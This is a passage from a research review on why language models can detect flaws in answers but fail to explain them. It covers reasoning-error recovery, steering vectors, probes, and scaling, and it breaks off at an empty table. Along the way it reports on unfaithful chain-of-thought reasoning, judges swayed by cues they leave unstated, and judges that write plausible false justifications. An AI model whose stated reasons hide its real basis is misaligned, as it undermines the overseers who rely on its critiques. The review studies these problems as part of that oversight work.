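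Stopping the reasoning right after the error left the R1 models' recovery rates about the same or higher. Qwen3-4B's rate rose to 80.5%, higher than its open and silent recoveries combined in the original condition. A model stopped at this point has no chance to reflect on the error before writing a solution, so the high rates are consistent with the model solving the problem afresh.

When no error was inserted, a right answer followed wrong reasoning in at most 1.9% of runs, partly because the reasoning was seldom wrong. Among runs with wrong reasoning, the models recovered from these natural errors in 5% to 11% of cases on GSM8K, far below the rates for inserted errors. The most likely reason is that these models would almost never calculate 3 + 4 = 6 themselves, so calculating again corrects it. When a model's own reasoning fails, the model may well be unable to solve the problem, so calculating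 again fails too. Tsui found a similar contrast between inserted and natural errors. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that a search for natural errors that models corrected without comment found them only on problems the model had probably seen in training.

### The critique vector

Phan and colleagues then looked for the proposed mechanism in the activations. For 1,000 training problems, they paired two runs that both reached the right answer. One was an ordinary run with correct reasoning, and the other had recovered silently from an inserted error. They averaged the hidden states over the tokens of each final answer and computed

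critique vector = average of (recovered run − ordinary run).

If the average state is (1, 3) in ordinary runs and (4, 3) in recovered runs, the vector is (3, 0). To steer a model, the researchers add the vector, multiplied by a number α, to the hidden state at one layer:

new state = old state + α × critique vector.

With α at 1, all four models became slightly better at finding the wrong step in existing solutions. Accuracy rose by 1.8 to 2.5 points on ProcessBench, a collection of mathematics solutions, and by 1.3 to 7.3 points on BIG-Bench Mistake. With α at −1, accuracy fell for every model on both benchmarks. Steering had a larger effect on recovery from inserted errors. Qwen3-4B's accuracy on those GSM8K problems rose from 77% to nearly 90% with the vector added, and fell to just over 50% with it subtracted. On unaltered GSM8K problems, adding the vector changed accuracy by between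 −1 and +5 points.

Unlike the error direction that Yuan and colleagues tested, this vector reliably changes what a model does, but it is less clear what the vector represents. The words most closely associated with it include "wrongly", "Nope", "Wait" and several Chinese words for "but". Steering with it may make a model more likely to object in general, which could help a model that lets too many errors pass even if its ability to tell sound steps from wrong ones stayed the same. Steering also made Qwen3-4B somewhat worse at approving sound solutions.

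The vector may also reflect the faulty text itself, since only the recovered runs have an error in the reasoning before the answer. To check this, Phan and colleagues trained a probe to tell recovered runs from ordinary ones, then applied it to runs in which the inserted error had led to a wrong answer. It labelled 64–68% of these as recovered, which the researchers regard as close to the 50% expected from random guessing. But the probe had separated ordinary from recovered runs almost perfectly, so it would seldom label an ordinary run as recovered. The much higher rate for runs with wrong answers suggests that the probe mostly detects faulty reasoning.

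A second probe distinguished recovered from unrecovered runs with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.99 on GSM8K. Both groups contain inserted errors, so this difference does relate to recovery. However, the hidden states come from the final answer, where only the recovered runs contain correct calculations. The probe may be responding to the correction as the model writes it, which would not show that the model had detected the error beforehand.

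### Separating a judgement from the words that express it

A model might also assess an answer correctly but fail to express that assessment in the required words. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, tested this by changing the instructions while keeping the answer under review the same. Four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters answered questions from four datasets and then judged their own answers. The researchers applied a probe to the hidden state just before each verdict. The probe's weights were the average state for correct answers minus the average state for incorrect ones. Its AUROC was 0.815 when they asked "Is the proposed answer correct?", but the same probe scored 0.650 when they asked "Is the proposed answer incorrect?"

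Just before a verdict, the hidden state contains information both about the answer and about the word that should come next. Suppose that it has only two numbers, the first for how sound the answer is and the second for how strongly the model leans towards "Yes". The original probe adds them together:

| Answer | Question | Hidden state | Original probe | First number only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
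| Sound | Correct? | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| Flawed | Correct? | (−1, −1) | −2 | −1 |
| Sound | Incorrect? | (1, −1) | 0 | 1 |
| Flawed | Incorrect? | (−1, 1) | 0 | −1 |

After negation, the original probe gives both answers the same score. Subtracting the two states for the same answer shows what to remove. For the sound answer, (1, 1) − (1, −1) = (0, 2). Soundness cancels out, leaving only the number that depends on the wording.

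Real hidden states are far larger, so Jang and colleagues computed such differences for many inputs and used singular value decomposition, a method for finding the main directions along which a set of vectors varies. They typically kept eight directions. If *w* is the original probe and the columns of *E* are these directions, the adjusted probe is

*w*′ = *w* − *EE*ᵀ*w*.

The original probe requires information about which answers are right, but finding the directions does not. The differences came from changes in response format, such as "True" in place of "Yes", and from negated questions about two other tasks. The negated question about correctness was not used to find the directions, so it could serve as a test.

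| Instruction | Model's verdict | Original probe | Adjusted probe | Probe trained on this instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Is the proposed answer correct?" | 0.788 | 0.815 | 0.818 | 0.815 |
| "Is the proposed answer incorrect?" | 0.665 | 0.650 | 0.802 | 0.805 |
| Reply "No" if the answer is right | 0.617 | 0.640 | 0.781 | 0.805 |
| Reply "False" if the answer is right | 0.593 | 0.665 | 0.787 | 0.803 |

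The adjustment recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy. This doesn't show that these models have much hidden knowledge, because on the ordinary question the probe beat the model's own verdict by less than 0.03. In another test, which paired each question with one right and one wrong option so that difficulty could not help the probe, the original probe scored 0.885 and the verdict 0.881. The internal judgement was much better than the verdict only when the instructions were awkward.

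The verdict and the original probe also failed in different cases. On negated trivia questions, Qwen2.5-14B's verdicts remained good (AUROC 0.853), but the probe fell to 0.174, ranking most pairs backwards. Qwen2.5-7B apparently often overlooked the negation, and its verdicts fell to 0.432, while the probe scored 0.684.

To check that the judgement had stayed the same, Jang and colleagues fitted the probe to each model's own verdicts on the ordinary question. They then tested it on cases where the model contradicted itself when they negated the question. The probe still predicted the ordinary verdict from the hidden state under the negated question, with a median AUROC of 0.953.

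Some evidence also suggests that models use this information. Steering along the original probe's direction at an intermediate layer raised the share of "correct" verdicts by 9.3 percentage points between the lowest and highest settings. When the verdicts were labelled A for correct and B for incorrect, the share rose by 4.3 points, and with the letters swapped it rose by 2.7. A direction that only favoured one letter would have had the opposite effect after the swap.

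A test that asks whether an answer is incorrect may therefore make a model seem worse at detecting flaws than it is. Saunders and colleagues reduced this risk by training their models on the question they used. Jang and colleagues' follow-up tests included models of up to 32 billion parameters, but every verdict was a single word, symbol or short sentence. Because the tests did not ask for written critiques, they don't show whether a model that misstated its verdict could have explained the flaw.

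### What "knows about the flaw" can mean

OpenAI's 2022 claim that models "know about" problems they do not articulate could mean something different in each of these experiments. For Gekhman and colleagues, a model knows a fact if its activations rank right answers above wrong ones. It could do that by recognising the right answer, without any information about what is wrong with the others. In the work by Yuan and colleagues, the activations mostly predict failure. Phan and colleagues show that a model can reach the right result after writing a wrong one, perhaps by recalculating it, and that its activations differ in these cases. The stable judgement that Jang and colleagues found comes closest to OpenAI's meaning, but it is only a judgement of right or wrong, with no explanation.

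A hidden critique would also have to include where the flaw is and why it is a flaw. A probe trained only on whether final answers are right isn't directly trained to find where the reasoning failed, so *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) also trains probes on the failing step itself. Reasons are harder to extract, because someone has to turn activations into words. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to do this, but the resulting descriptions cover things like which inputs activate a feature, not what is wrong with an answer.

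## Why do detecting and explaining come apart, and when is explaining the easier task?

A model can reject a flawed answer because of evidence that has little to do with the flaw, and then it has no critique to give. This is one of six possible explanations for the gap, and several may apply at once. Only some imply that the model has information about the flaw that it does not express.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Does the model have information about the specific flaw? |
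|---|---|---|
| The verdict rests on a cue that is not the flaw | Changing the cue changes the verdict | No |
| The evidence is statistical and hard to put into words | The gap is large on matters of taste and small where a simple rule applies | Some, but not in a form it can state |
| A critique must pick one true statement out of many | The gap grows with the number of places a flaw could be, and shrinks with extra attempts | Not necessarily |
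| Training rewarded verdicts, not reasons | Training on reasons narrows the gap | Possibly |
| The model could state the flaw but does not | A different request brings out the critique | Yes |
| Guessing or incomplete reference answers create the gap | Better scoring removes it | The gap is no evidence either way |

### Cues and evidence that is hard to state

OpenAI's researchers suspected in 2022 that their discriminator might recognise careless contractors by their writing style. If 80% of one contractor's summaries were flawed and 20% of another's, a discriminator that only told the two styles apart would judge 80% of the summaries correctly, but it could not identify the flaws to explain in a critique.

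One of OpenAI's side experiments removed this cue by having the same contractor write both an honest summary and a misleading one with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw. The discriminator still picked out the honest summary more often than a method that scored model-written critiques, even when that method used the best of many critiques. Recognising the writer cannot explain that difference, but other cues might, since a deliberately misleading summary could differ in tone or length. The critique scores also measured helpfulness rather than the severity of the flaw.

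Researchers can also add a cue themselves. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), a model compares two responses and briefly justifies its choice. The researchers label the responses as written by a human, an expert or a language model, or as dating from 1950 or 2025. Only the labels change, so a consistent shift in verdicts must come from them. The researchers then check whether the justification mentions the labels.

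Superficial features such as length can mislead a judge. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) had another model pad out the worse of two responses. A small Qwen 3 model that gave its verdicts directly then scored only 73.9% for consistency. On a dataset where the better response is usually longer, a preference for length would instead produce correct verdicts with no valid reason behind them, and so a CD gap.

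People who tell cats from dogs at a glance rely on real features of the animals, but they may be using hundreds of weak clues, none of them decisive. A model could likewise respond to many small differences between valid and invalid proofs without being able to name a faulty step.

Models can fail to explain a decision even when the explanation is easy to put into words, which suggests that hard-to-state rules are not the main cause of the gap. *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (2024) describes a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned to classify texts by simple rules, such as whether they contained a digit or a French word. The model was poor at stating these rules, although a few words would have been enough. The researchers suggested, but did not test, that fine-tuning had in effect added a linear classifier to the model's final activations, which would let the model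 apply a rule without being able to describe it. Stating a general rule is a different task from criticising one answer, so this is only indirect evidence about critiques.

### Choosing one statement out of many

A verdict has two possible values, whereas a critique of a ten-step solution has to name the right step and say what is wrong with it. Suppose that a model's evidence gives each step a 20% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The chance that at least one step is wrong is

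1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 0.89.

The model can therefore assign an 89% probability to the solution being flawed even though each individual step is probably sound. Asking more insistently for a critique would not help, because the model has not identified a particular faulty step. It would have to check the steps more carefully.

Some earlier results fit this explanation. The judges that Mittal and Arike tested rejected most altered steps when shown one step at a time, but often failed to locate the altered steps in full solutions. In OpenAI's study, eight critiques of each summary led to better choices than one. But the number of possible critiques can't explain every result, because critiques did better than verdicts on addition, even though a seven-digit sum allows 63 single-digit corrections.

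### Have models learned to give reasons, and do they give them unasked?

Developers who reward a model only for correct verdicts give it no direct incentive to find the right reasons. Some tests of critiques have also scored only the verdict. *RealCritic* (2025) points out that poor critiques can pass CriticBench, the benchmark by Lin and colleagues, for this reason. A developer could improve a model's score on such a test without improving its explanations.

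But a lack of training on reasons cannot fully explain the gap. OpenAI's 2022 models were also trained on critiques, and their verdicts still led to better choices of summaries than their critiques did. However, those models only learned to imitate critiques and received no reward for finding valid ones.

If a model can state a flaw but doesn't, a different request should elicit the critique, even if it gives no information about the flaw. Yang and Wang (2026) come close to testing this in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*. They gave 14 models 30 pairs of mechanics problems. Each pair contained a valid problem and a version with a changed value or assumption that made it physically impossible. The models had to finish with a status of "solved" or "cannot solve", and the instructions did not warn them that a problem might be flawed.

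One problem concerns a beam resting on a bed that can push it up but not pull it down. The loads should lift the left end by 3.49 mm, but the flawed version includes a gauge reading that puts this end 2.84 mm lower than before. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 pointed out the contradiction, solved the problem without the reading and reported "solved". Sonnet 5, also from Anthropic, took the reading as confirmation that the end had stayed in contact with the bed.

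Three recent Anthropic models, Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, failed to reject 12 of the 90 flawed problems they received in total. They stated the flaw in all 12 cases, and in 11 they went on to solve a corrected problem. This is the opposite of the usual gap, in which a model rejects a problem without stating the flaw. The missing rejections probably reflect how the models reported the result, not an inability to judge. Eight of the 12 cases involved the same type of beam problem, where ignoring the gauge is a natural repair.

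Yang and Wang later retested four Anthropic models with a form that offered "flawed" instead of "cannot solve" and asked for the type of defect and a reason. The form did not tell the models to check for flaws.

| Model | Flawed problems rejected, original form | Flawed problems rejected, new form | Valid problems solved, original form | Valid problems solved, new form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 12 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 28 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
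| Opus 4.8 | 9 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 24 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 27 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 11 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

The new form may mainly have changed what Opus 5 and Sonnet 5.5 reported, since in the first round they had stated the flaw in every problem they failed to reject. Opus 4.8 had stated it in only 8 of 23 such cases. The new form probably also prompted that model to look for flaws, because asking for a defect type suggests there may be one. A better result after a new request therefore doesn't prove that the model had already found the flaw. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because Opus 5 had rejected 23, 26 and 29 flawed problems in three earlier runs with the original form but only 12 in the retest, and Yang and Wang could not tell why.

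When models did reject a flawed problem, they nearly always gave the right reason. In the first round, 13 of the 14 models made a total of 279 correct rejections and named the planted flaw in 275 of them. This is probably because they found the contradiction while attempting the calculation, so their reason for rejecting the problem was also their explanation of the flaw.

The remaining model, gpt-oss-120b, rejected 10 flawed problems and 14 valid ones, and its only stated reason each time was that the calculation was too difficult to do by hand. The 10 correct rejections lacked the right explanation, but they are not evidence that it detected any flaws.

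### Explanations marked wrong by mistake

Incomplete reference answers can make a valid critique look false, which creates an apparent gap between detecting and explaining flaws. In *Eval-Pair Matrix*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) planted errors by altering a fact in the passages a model used to answer a question, in one case changing a 48% rise in basketball attendance to 35%. Three models, including the one that wrote the answer, then judged the answer against the original passages. The judges could flag any error, but an automatic label recorded only whether the answer had adopted the altered fact.

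A person reviewed 25 flags that counted as false alarms under this label. Twenty-two pointed to other real errors, two came from mistakes in the label, and one was unclear. One answer avoided the planted error but attributed changes in lease accounting to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, while the sources attributed the relevant rule to the body that sets accounting standards.

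The grading rule in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* would reject an explanation that named a real error other than the expected one. Suppose that 20 out of 100 correct verdicts come with explanations that name a different error, and half of those errors are real. The grading rule would then give a spurious correctness rate of 20%, when the true rate is 10%.

We cannot determine how large this correction should be in general from Selvam and Ghosh's review, because it was small, relied on one reviewer, and was meant to explain the apparent false alarms rather than estimate their frequency. Other real errors are also less common when researchers plant a single mistake in an otherwise correct answer. Guessing cannot explain the whole gap either, since RRM-32B gave mismatched reasons for far more of its correct verdicts than guessing would account for.

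### Finding the right sentence and misjudging it

Models can also find the important sentence in a text and still give the wrong verdict. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (Zhang and Beheshti, 2026) tested 15 open models on pairs of clinical notes in English, Chinese and Japanese. The notes in each pair described the same case but differed in one sentence. For example, one might correctly blame an infection on *Haemophilus influenzae* and the other wrongly blame *Streptococcus pneumoniae*. The models read each note separately, quoted evidence, analysed it and then said whether the note contained an error.

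The most common failure was to call both notes wrong. Zhang and Beheshti checked whether the quoted evidence in these cases overlapped with the sentence that differed. On MS-Test, a set of English notes, the averages across the 15 models were roughly:

| Notes in which the model cited the relevant sentence | Share of pairs where it called both notes wrong |
|---|---|
| Both notes | 38% |
| Only the flawed note | 32% |
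| Only the sound note | 12% |
| Neither note | 18% |

The models cited the erroneous sentence in about 70% of these flawed notes, whereas picking a sentence at random would find it in 12.6%. Zhang and Beheshti call this a gap between localisation and judgement.

The models also cited the corresponding sentence in about half of the sound notes, where it contained no error, so their citations do not show that they could explain errors they failed to detect. A sentence that names a diagnosis or a bacterium is an obvious place to look for a mistake, whether or not there is one. The difference between 70% and 50% suggests that the error had some influence, but much of the apparent localisation would have occurred without it. Zhang and Beheshti caution that citing a sentence does not show that a model understands it.

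They also report that 13 of the 15 models judged both notes correctly in fewer than 25% of pairs, the rate expected from tossing a coin for each note. This makes the models look worse than they were. A model that often gives two similar notes the same verdict will seldom get both right, but it will seldom get both wrong either. The comparison that shows whether it can tell them apart is

share with both right − share with both wrong = hit rate − false-alarm rate.

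Pairs in which the model flags both notes add equally to the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, so they cancel out when one rate is subtracted from the other. Qwen 3-32B had a hit rate of 69.4% and a false-alarm rate of 48.6%, a difference of 20.8 points. It got both notes right in 28.0% of pairs, so it must have got both wrong in about 7%. Gemma 3-4B flagged 94.2% of flawed notes and 92.8% of sound ones, so it could barely tell them apart.

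Much of the problem was that the models flagged too many notes as wrong, though some flagged too few. When instructed to prefer "no error" in ambiguous cases, seven of the 15 models went from flagging most notes to flagging a minority on at least one dataset. At least 13 still got both notes right in fewer than 25% of pairs. GPT-5 mini, a commercial model from August 2025, reached 42.3% on MS-Test, compared with 24.3% for the best open model.

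The judges in Selvam and Ghosh's study had an easier task, because they could compare each answer with its sources. When they flagged an error, they cited one of the altered passages 94.0–98.5% of the time. A random choice would have succeeded about a fifth of the time, since the researchers altered an average of three of the roughly 15 passages per question. But the judges missed about 17% of the answers that had adopted the altered fact, so they were more likely to overlook an error than to cite the wrong passage for one they had flagged.

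The two studies probably differ because of how a judge reaches its verdict. When a judge compares "35%" with a source that gives 48%, it finds the error and the evidence for it at the same time. In a clinical note, a judge can find the sentence that names the bacterium and still lack the medical knowledge to tell whether that bacterium is the right one.

### How writing a critique can produce the detection

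A model may detect a flaw only after it starts writing a critique. In one example from Zhang and colleagues (2024), Carol spends four hours writing a song, half as long recording it and 90 minutes editing it, and the question is what percentage of the time she spent editing. A language model correctly calculates the total as 7.5 hours, but then divides 90 by 7.5 and answers 12%. A classifier that scored the solution directly gave it a correctness score of 0.84. A verifier that reasoned before scoring wrote that the editing time should be in hours, calculated 1.5/7.5 = 20%, and rejected the solution. Its average score over several checks was 0.25.

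A model that gives a direct verdict has to do all its checking in the computation that produces a single token. If it writes out the check instead, it can use each intermediate result in the next step. The verifier could compare 12% with 20% because it had just calculated the 20%.

Experiments by Zhang and colleagues suggest that the reasoning made the difference. They trained one verifier to answer "Yes" or "No" directly and another to reason first. The direct version chose solutions about as well as an ordinary classifier, or slightly better, while the reasoning version did substantially better on most tasks. The reasoning version used more computation, since it normally averaged over 32 written checks for each score. But the content of the checks also mattered, because verifiers performed better when they had trained on checks written with the help of a reference solution.

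Jayarao and colleagues compared direct and reasoned verdicts from the same models. These are the results for Qwen 3 4B on RewardBench, a collection of paired responses:

| Type of question | Direct verdict | Several direct verdicts combined | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 95.1% | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| Difficult chat | 60.1% | 61.7% | 78.8% |
| Safety | 84.2% | 84.5% | 87.7% |
| Reasoning | 77.1% | 77.8% | 96.1% |

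Combining several direct verdicts tripled the computation but raised average accuracy by less than a point. Having the judge reason first raised it by 10.5 points and used only 1.5 to 2.5 times as much computation as one direct verdict, so extra computation alone does not explain the gain. Padding also affected the judge's verdicts less when it reasoned first, with consistency rising from 73.9% to 83.5%. On safety questions, however, giving the model a list of criteria without asking it to reason worked even better, with 95.3% accuracy.

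Reasoning helps most when a problem has to be worked out in steps. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters with reasoning switched on and off. Accuracy improved most in mathematics and coding, but on safety and knowledge questions it improved little and sometimes fell. In the cases examined, reasoning helped when a judge had to check intermediate steps, made no difference when the better response was obvious, and did harm when it introduced irrelevant considerations.

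Stronger models may also need the written reasons less. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), researchers told judges to omit the explanation they normally wrote before a verdict. On difficult questions, Qwen3-30B's judgements became much less stable, while DeepSeek-V3's stayed stable or improved. The test measured the consistency of the verdicts, not their accuracy.

A written check can also lead a model to accept a flaw. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* describes critics that adopted a proposed answer's rule or assumptions and tested the answer against those instead of the original problem. On one set of tasks, 85–100% of the reviews of wrongly accepted answers showed this pattern. Such a critic can write a detailed check without ever testing the mistaken assumption.

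Critiques may even reveal flaws that a model could never learn to detect from human verdicts. OpenAI's researchers gave the hypothetical example of a common security vulnerability that nobody has discovered. People would label code containing it as sound, and a discriminator trained on those labels would learn to do the same. But if a critic described the vulnerability, people might be able to confirm it. Explaining would then be easier than detecting, because people could recognise a correct explanation of a flaw they could not have found themselves.

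## Does the gap shrink in larger models and with longer reasoning?

Larger models write better critiques and usually give better verdicts, but there is much less evidence on whether the gap between them shrinks. In the few recent comparisons that score both verdicts and explanations, the explanations improved more with size. Longer reasoning improved the explanations in three pairs of models and made them worse in a fourth.

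Critiques can improve without the gap shrinking. Suppose a small model recognises 50 of 100 flaws and explains 30 of those, while a large one recognises 80 and explains 60. The CD gap is the difference between the two counts, so it is 20 flaws for both models. Spurious correctness is the share of recognised flaws that a model fails to explain, so it falls from 40% for the small model to 25% for the large one.

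### Subtler flaws and easy tests

Many studies have each model criticise its own answers, so a larger critic also faces different flaws. To separate the effect of the critic's size from that of the flaws, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had GPT-4o and 14 open models of 2 to 72 billion parameters judge one another's answers. Where possible, they took four right and four wrong answers to each problem from each model. When a stronger model had written the answers, the judges rejected far fewer of the wrong ones and accepted only slightly more of the right ones. A larger model can therefore be a better critic and still get the same score as a smaller one when each judges its own answers.

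As models get stronger, their justifications for wrong answers may also become harder to see through. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) used three language models as readers to measure how well models' justifications help a reader tell right answers from wrong ones. Four frontier models answered more questions correctly than three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, but did not consistently do better on this measure. The differences between strong and weak models came mainly from wrong answers. On school arithmetic, Qwen3 and Llama 4 Maverick scored far lower on this measure for their wrong answers than the small models did for theirs.

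On easy tests, a gap can disappear simply because there is little left to improve. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measured the benefit of a judge as

verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right.

A judge can improve accuracy less when most answers are already right. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. If 50 of 100 answers are right, it accepts 45 right answers and 15 wrong ones, so 75% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 25 points. If 90 of the 100 are right, it accepts 81 right answers and 3 wrong ones, and the gain is only about 6 points. The CD gap shrinks for the same reason when few pairs contain one good answer and one bad one.

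Zhou and colleagues found a similar limit for judges. Judges did better on medium-difficulty problems the more of them they could solve themselves, but this ability made almost no difference on easy problems.

### Larger models criticising their own answers

In a 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues, contractors found fewer flaws in stronger models' summaries, which made those summaries harder to criticise. Even so, contractors rated a larger model's critiques of its own summaries as helpful more often. The trend held when the researchers counted only summaries in which a contractor had found a flaw. When they paired critics and generators of different sizes, larger models wrote better critiques, and their output was also harder to criticise, but the improvement in critiques was the stronger effect.

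This result compares critiques with the difficulty of the answers, not with verdicts. Critiques could become more helpful while the CD gap on summaries stayed flat because verdicts improved too.

The larger models also improved their own summaries by revising them, while the smallest gained little or nothing from revision. Small models did particularly badly when they had to revise a summary in response to a critique and could not keep the original.

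Saunders and colleagues did not claim the trend in critiques would last. The training data contained more critiques of strong models' summaries than of weak ones', though they thought this had little effect. Results on the synthetic tasks were less clear. They also did not know whether the trend would hold if both the answers and the critiques were trained with reinforcement learning.

A year later, Luo, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Critique Ability of Large Language Models*, found that most models were nearly useless as critics. Their benchmark, CriticBench (not the similarly named one by Lin and colleagues), has 1,000 answers each to school arithmetic problems, programming tasks and TruthfulQA questions, which test common misconceptions. Google's PaLM 2 models wrote the answers, half of which are wrong. The researchers chose convincing mistakes, such as the most frequent wrong answer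 to a question or a program that passed most of its tests.

On arithmetic and TruthfulQA, medium and smaller pretrained models did about as well as random guessing, and only the largest PaLM 2 was clearly better. On code, even that model gave the right verdict 54.14% of the time.

When PaLM 2 models judged their own answers, accuracy rose with model size on arithmetic but stayed near chance on TruthfulQA. Luo and colleagues suggest that a model can catch a calculation slip by checking again, but if its answer came from a false belief, it will apply the same belief when it checks. Larger models were generally good at judging smaller models' answers, presumably because those contained more obvious mistakes.

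Every model wrote an analysis before its verdict, but Luo and colleagues scored only the verdict. They argued that sound reasoning and correct final answers usually go together. That assumption is weak for two-way verdicts, which are easy to guess. The results therefore show that larger models gave better verdicts, but not whether they gave better explanations.

### Judging compared with answering

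Later research on model size has mostly compared verdicts with answers, which is the GD gap. It bears on explanations indirectly, because

CD gap = GD gap − GC gap.

If larger models improve more at judging answers than at writing them, their critiques must improve as much as their judgments to keep the CD gap from widening.

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, followed the GD gap through training. They taught eight open models invented facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease, then tested whether each model could name the cure and whether it could confirm or reject a proposed one. A gap opened because the models learned to judge proposed answers before they could produce the right one. It usually closed as both scores approached their maximum, and it closed sooner in larger models. Phi-4 Mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, kept a gap throughout.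 A study that tests models at only one point in training may therefore find that the gap grows or shrinks with model size, depending on how well the models have learned the facts.

The same pattern appeared with real facts. GPT-5.4 was right half the time when asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013. When judging scores, it accepted 80% of correct ones and rejected 88% of incorrect ones, an average accuracy of 84%. The raw gap was 34 points, but correcting the verdicts for guessing reduces it to 18. Smaller versions of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3, distilled from the larger ones, had wider gaps.

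Lu and colleagues studied size more broadly, with 37 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on nine benchmarks. Larger models gave more accurate verdicts and rejected fewer right answers. The share of wrong answers they accepted followed no steady trend and often rose with size. A larger model can therefore give more accurate verdicts by raising fewer false alarms, without detecting more flaws.

Models that were better at solving problems were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or from other models in their family. As a result, recent models trained to reason, such as Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, gained very little from judging their own answers. They gained most from judging the answers of models in other families.

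This seems to conflict with earlier research on base models, which have had no training after pretraining. In that work, the advantage of verifying over generating grew with the computing power used in pretraining. Lu and colleagues point out that the earlier research covered older model families, which also gained more in the new tests. They suspect that newer models already check their work while answering. To test this, they searched the models' answers for phrases like "let me check", which appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, but only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. A model can write such phrases without checking its work well, or at all. If the explanation is right, the GD gap can shrink because models already do some of the judging while they answer.

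Small models may be no better at recognising valid reasoning than at producing it. A 2026 pilot study, *When The Verifier Is The Only Trustworthy Feedback Source*, tested this on a base model with 1.5 billion parameters, using 51 problems from a mathematics competition. The model had failed to solve each problem in 1,024 attempts. It met none of the criteria the researchers had set in advance, so they cancelled a planned run with a model of 7 billion parameters.

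The researchers then took 17 further measurements on models of up to 72 billion parameters, found almost no gap, and inferred a general limit on discrimination. A reviewer noticed that they had corrupted the reasoning but left the final answer visible, then measured the probability that the model assigned to that answer. A model could therefore assign the answer a high probability while ignoring the reasoning.

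Corrected tests showed that models of every confirmed size did respond to the corrupted reasoning. Training a model to follow instructions made its explicit verdicts five times as discriminating. On every problem, the probabilities of individual tokens also showed a sign of the corruption in the right place. The original test on the small model still failed, but the broader claim held only in part. An unexpected token can help locate an error, but it doesn't explain why the step is wrong.

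*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) reports the opposite extreme. Eight models answered between 16% and 99% of questions correctly, but GPT-5.4 agreed with 88–96% of their verdicts on other answers. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weakest at answering, agreement was 95.3%. These results suggest that even weak models can judge well, although a model could also score highly by rejecting nearly everything if most of the answers were flawed.

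### Do explanations catch up with verdicts?

Lai and colleagues scored both verdicts and reasons for two sizes of Qwen3, with 8 and 14 billion parameters:

| Dataset | Right verdict, 8B | Right verdict, 14B | Right verdict and matching reason, 8B | Right verdict and matching reason, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 72.9% | 74.1% | 39.5% | 44.5% |
| RewardBench 2 | 82.7% | 87.9% | 62.4% | 70.2% |
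| PPE-Preference | 62.2% | 65.2% | 34.1% | 41.1% |

On all three datasets, the larger model improved more on the stricter score, so the gap between the two scores shrank by 2.6 to 4.0 points. Lucky guesses may account for most of the remaining gap. On HelpSteer3, the 8B model gave the right verdict without a matching reason in 33% of comparisons, and the 14B model did so in 30%. If lucky guesses were as common as wrong verdicts, they would explain 27 of the 33 points for the 8B model and 26 of the 30 for the 14B model, leaving about 6 and 4 points unexplained.

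Lai and colleagues conclude that larger or more advanced models consistently have lower spurious correctness, but their results contain exceptions. GPT-OSS-120B gave a mismatched reason for 37.9% of its correct verdicts on HelpSteer3, while a reasoning version of Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters did so for 34.9%. Three specialised judges, all with 32 billion parameters, ranged from 32.9% to 59.0%, so differences in training can outweigh differences in size.

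In two commercial model families, the larger, more capable version also has the smaller gap. The gap is smaller in o3 than in o3-mini, and Wang, Liu and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash matched Gemini 3 Pro on verdicts but recovered considerably fewer of the reasons that people gave.

The gap narrows partly because verdicts have little room to improve, so any improvement in the reasons brings the two closer. All 20 models that Lai and colleagues tested scored between 72.5% and 79.9% on HelpSteer3, probably in part because people disagree about which answer is better. Tests with labels people dispute less might show less narrowing, or none.

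Reviewers' comments in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* also suggest that larger judges have better grounds for their verdicts. The reviewers found real checking behind essentially every correct verdict from a pairing of Qwen3.5 models with 122 and 35 billion parameters, but they called many of a weaker Qwen pairing's correct rejections lucky. When judges rejected right answers, however, they constructed a plausible false justification in 67–100% of cases, with the weakest pairing at the low end. A reader therefore can't take a detailed explanation from a strong judge as a sign that its verdict is right.

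*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reports a clearer trend on a related task, in which models explain their own classifications. The model edits a text with the aim of changing how it classifies that text, and the explanation is faithful if the classification does change. Each doubling in model size roughly doubled the odds of a faithful explanation. At that rate, a model that succeeded half the time would succeed about 67% of the time at twice the size and 80% at four times. But a model that explains its own classifications faithfully can still be wrong about the flaw in someone else's proof.

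### What longer reasoning changes

Lai and colleagues also tested four pairs of models with and without extended reasoning. Even the models without it wrote an analysis before the verdict, so the comparison is between less reasoning and more. Each cell gives the figure without extended reasoning first.

| Model | Accuracy, HelpSteer3 | Spurious, HelpSteer3 | Spurious, RewardBench 2 | Spurious, PPE-Preference |
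|---|---|---|---|---|
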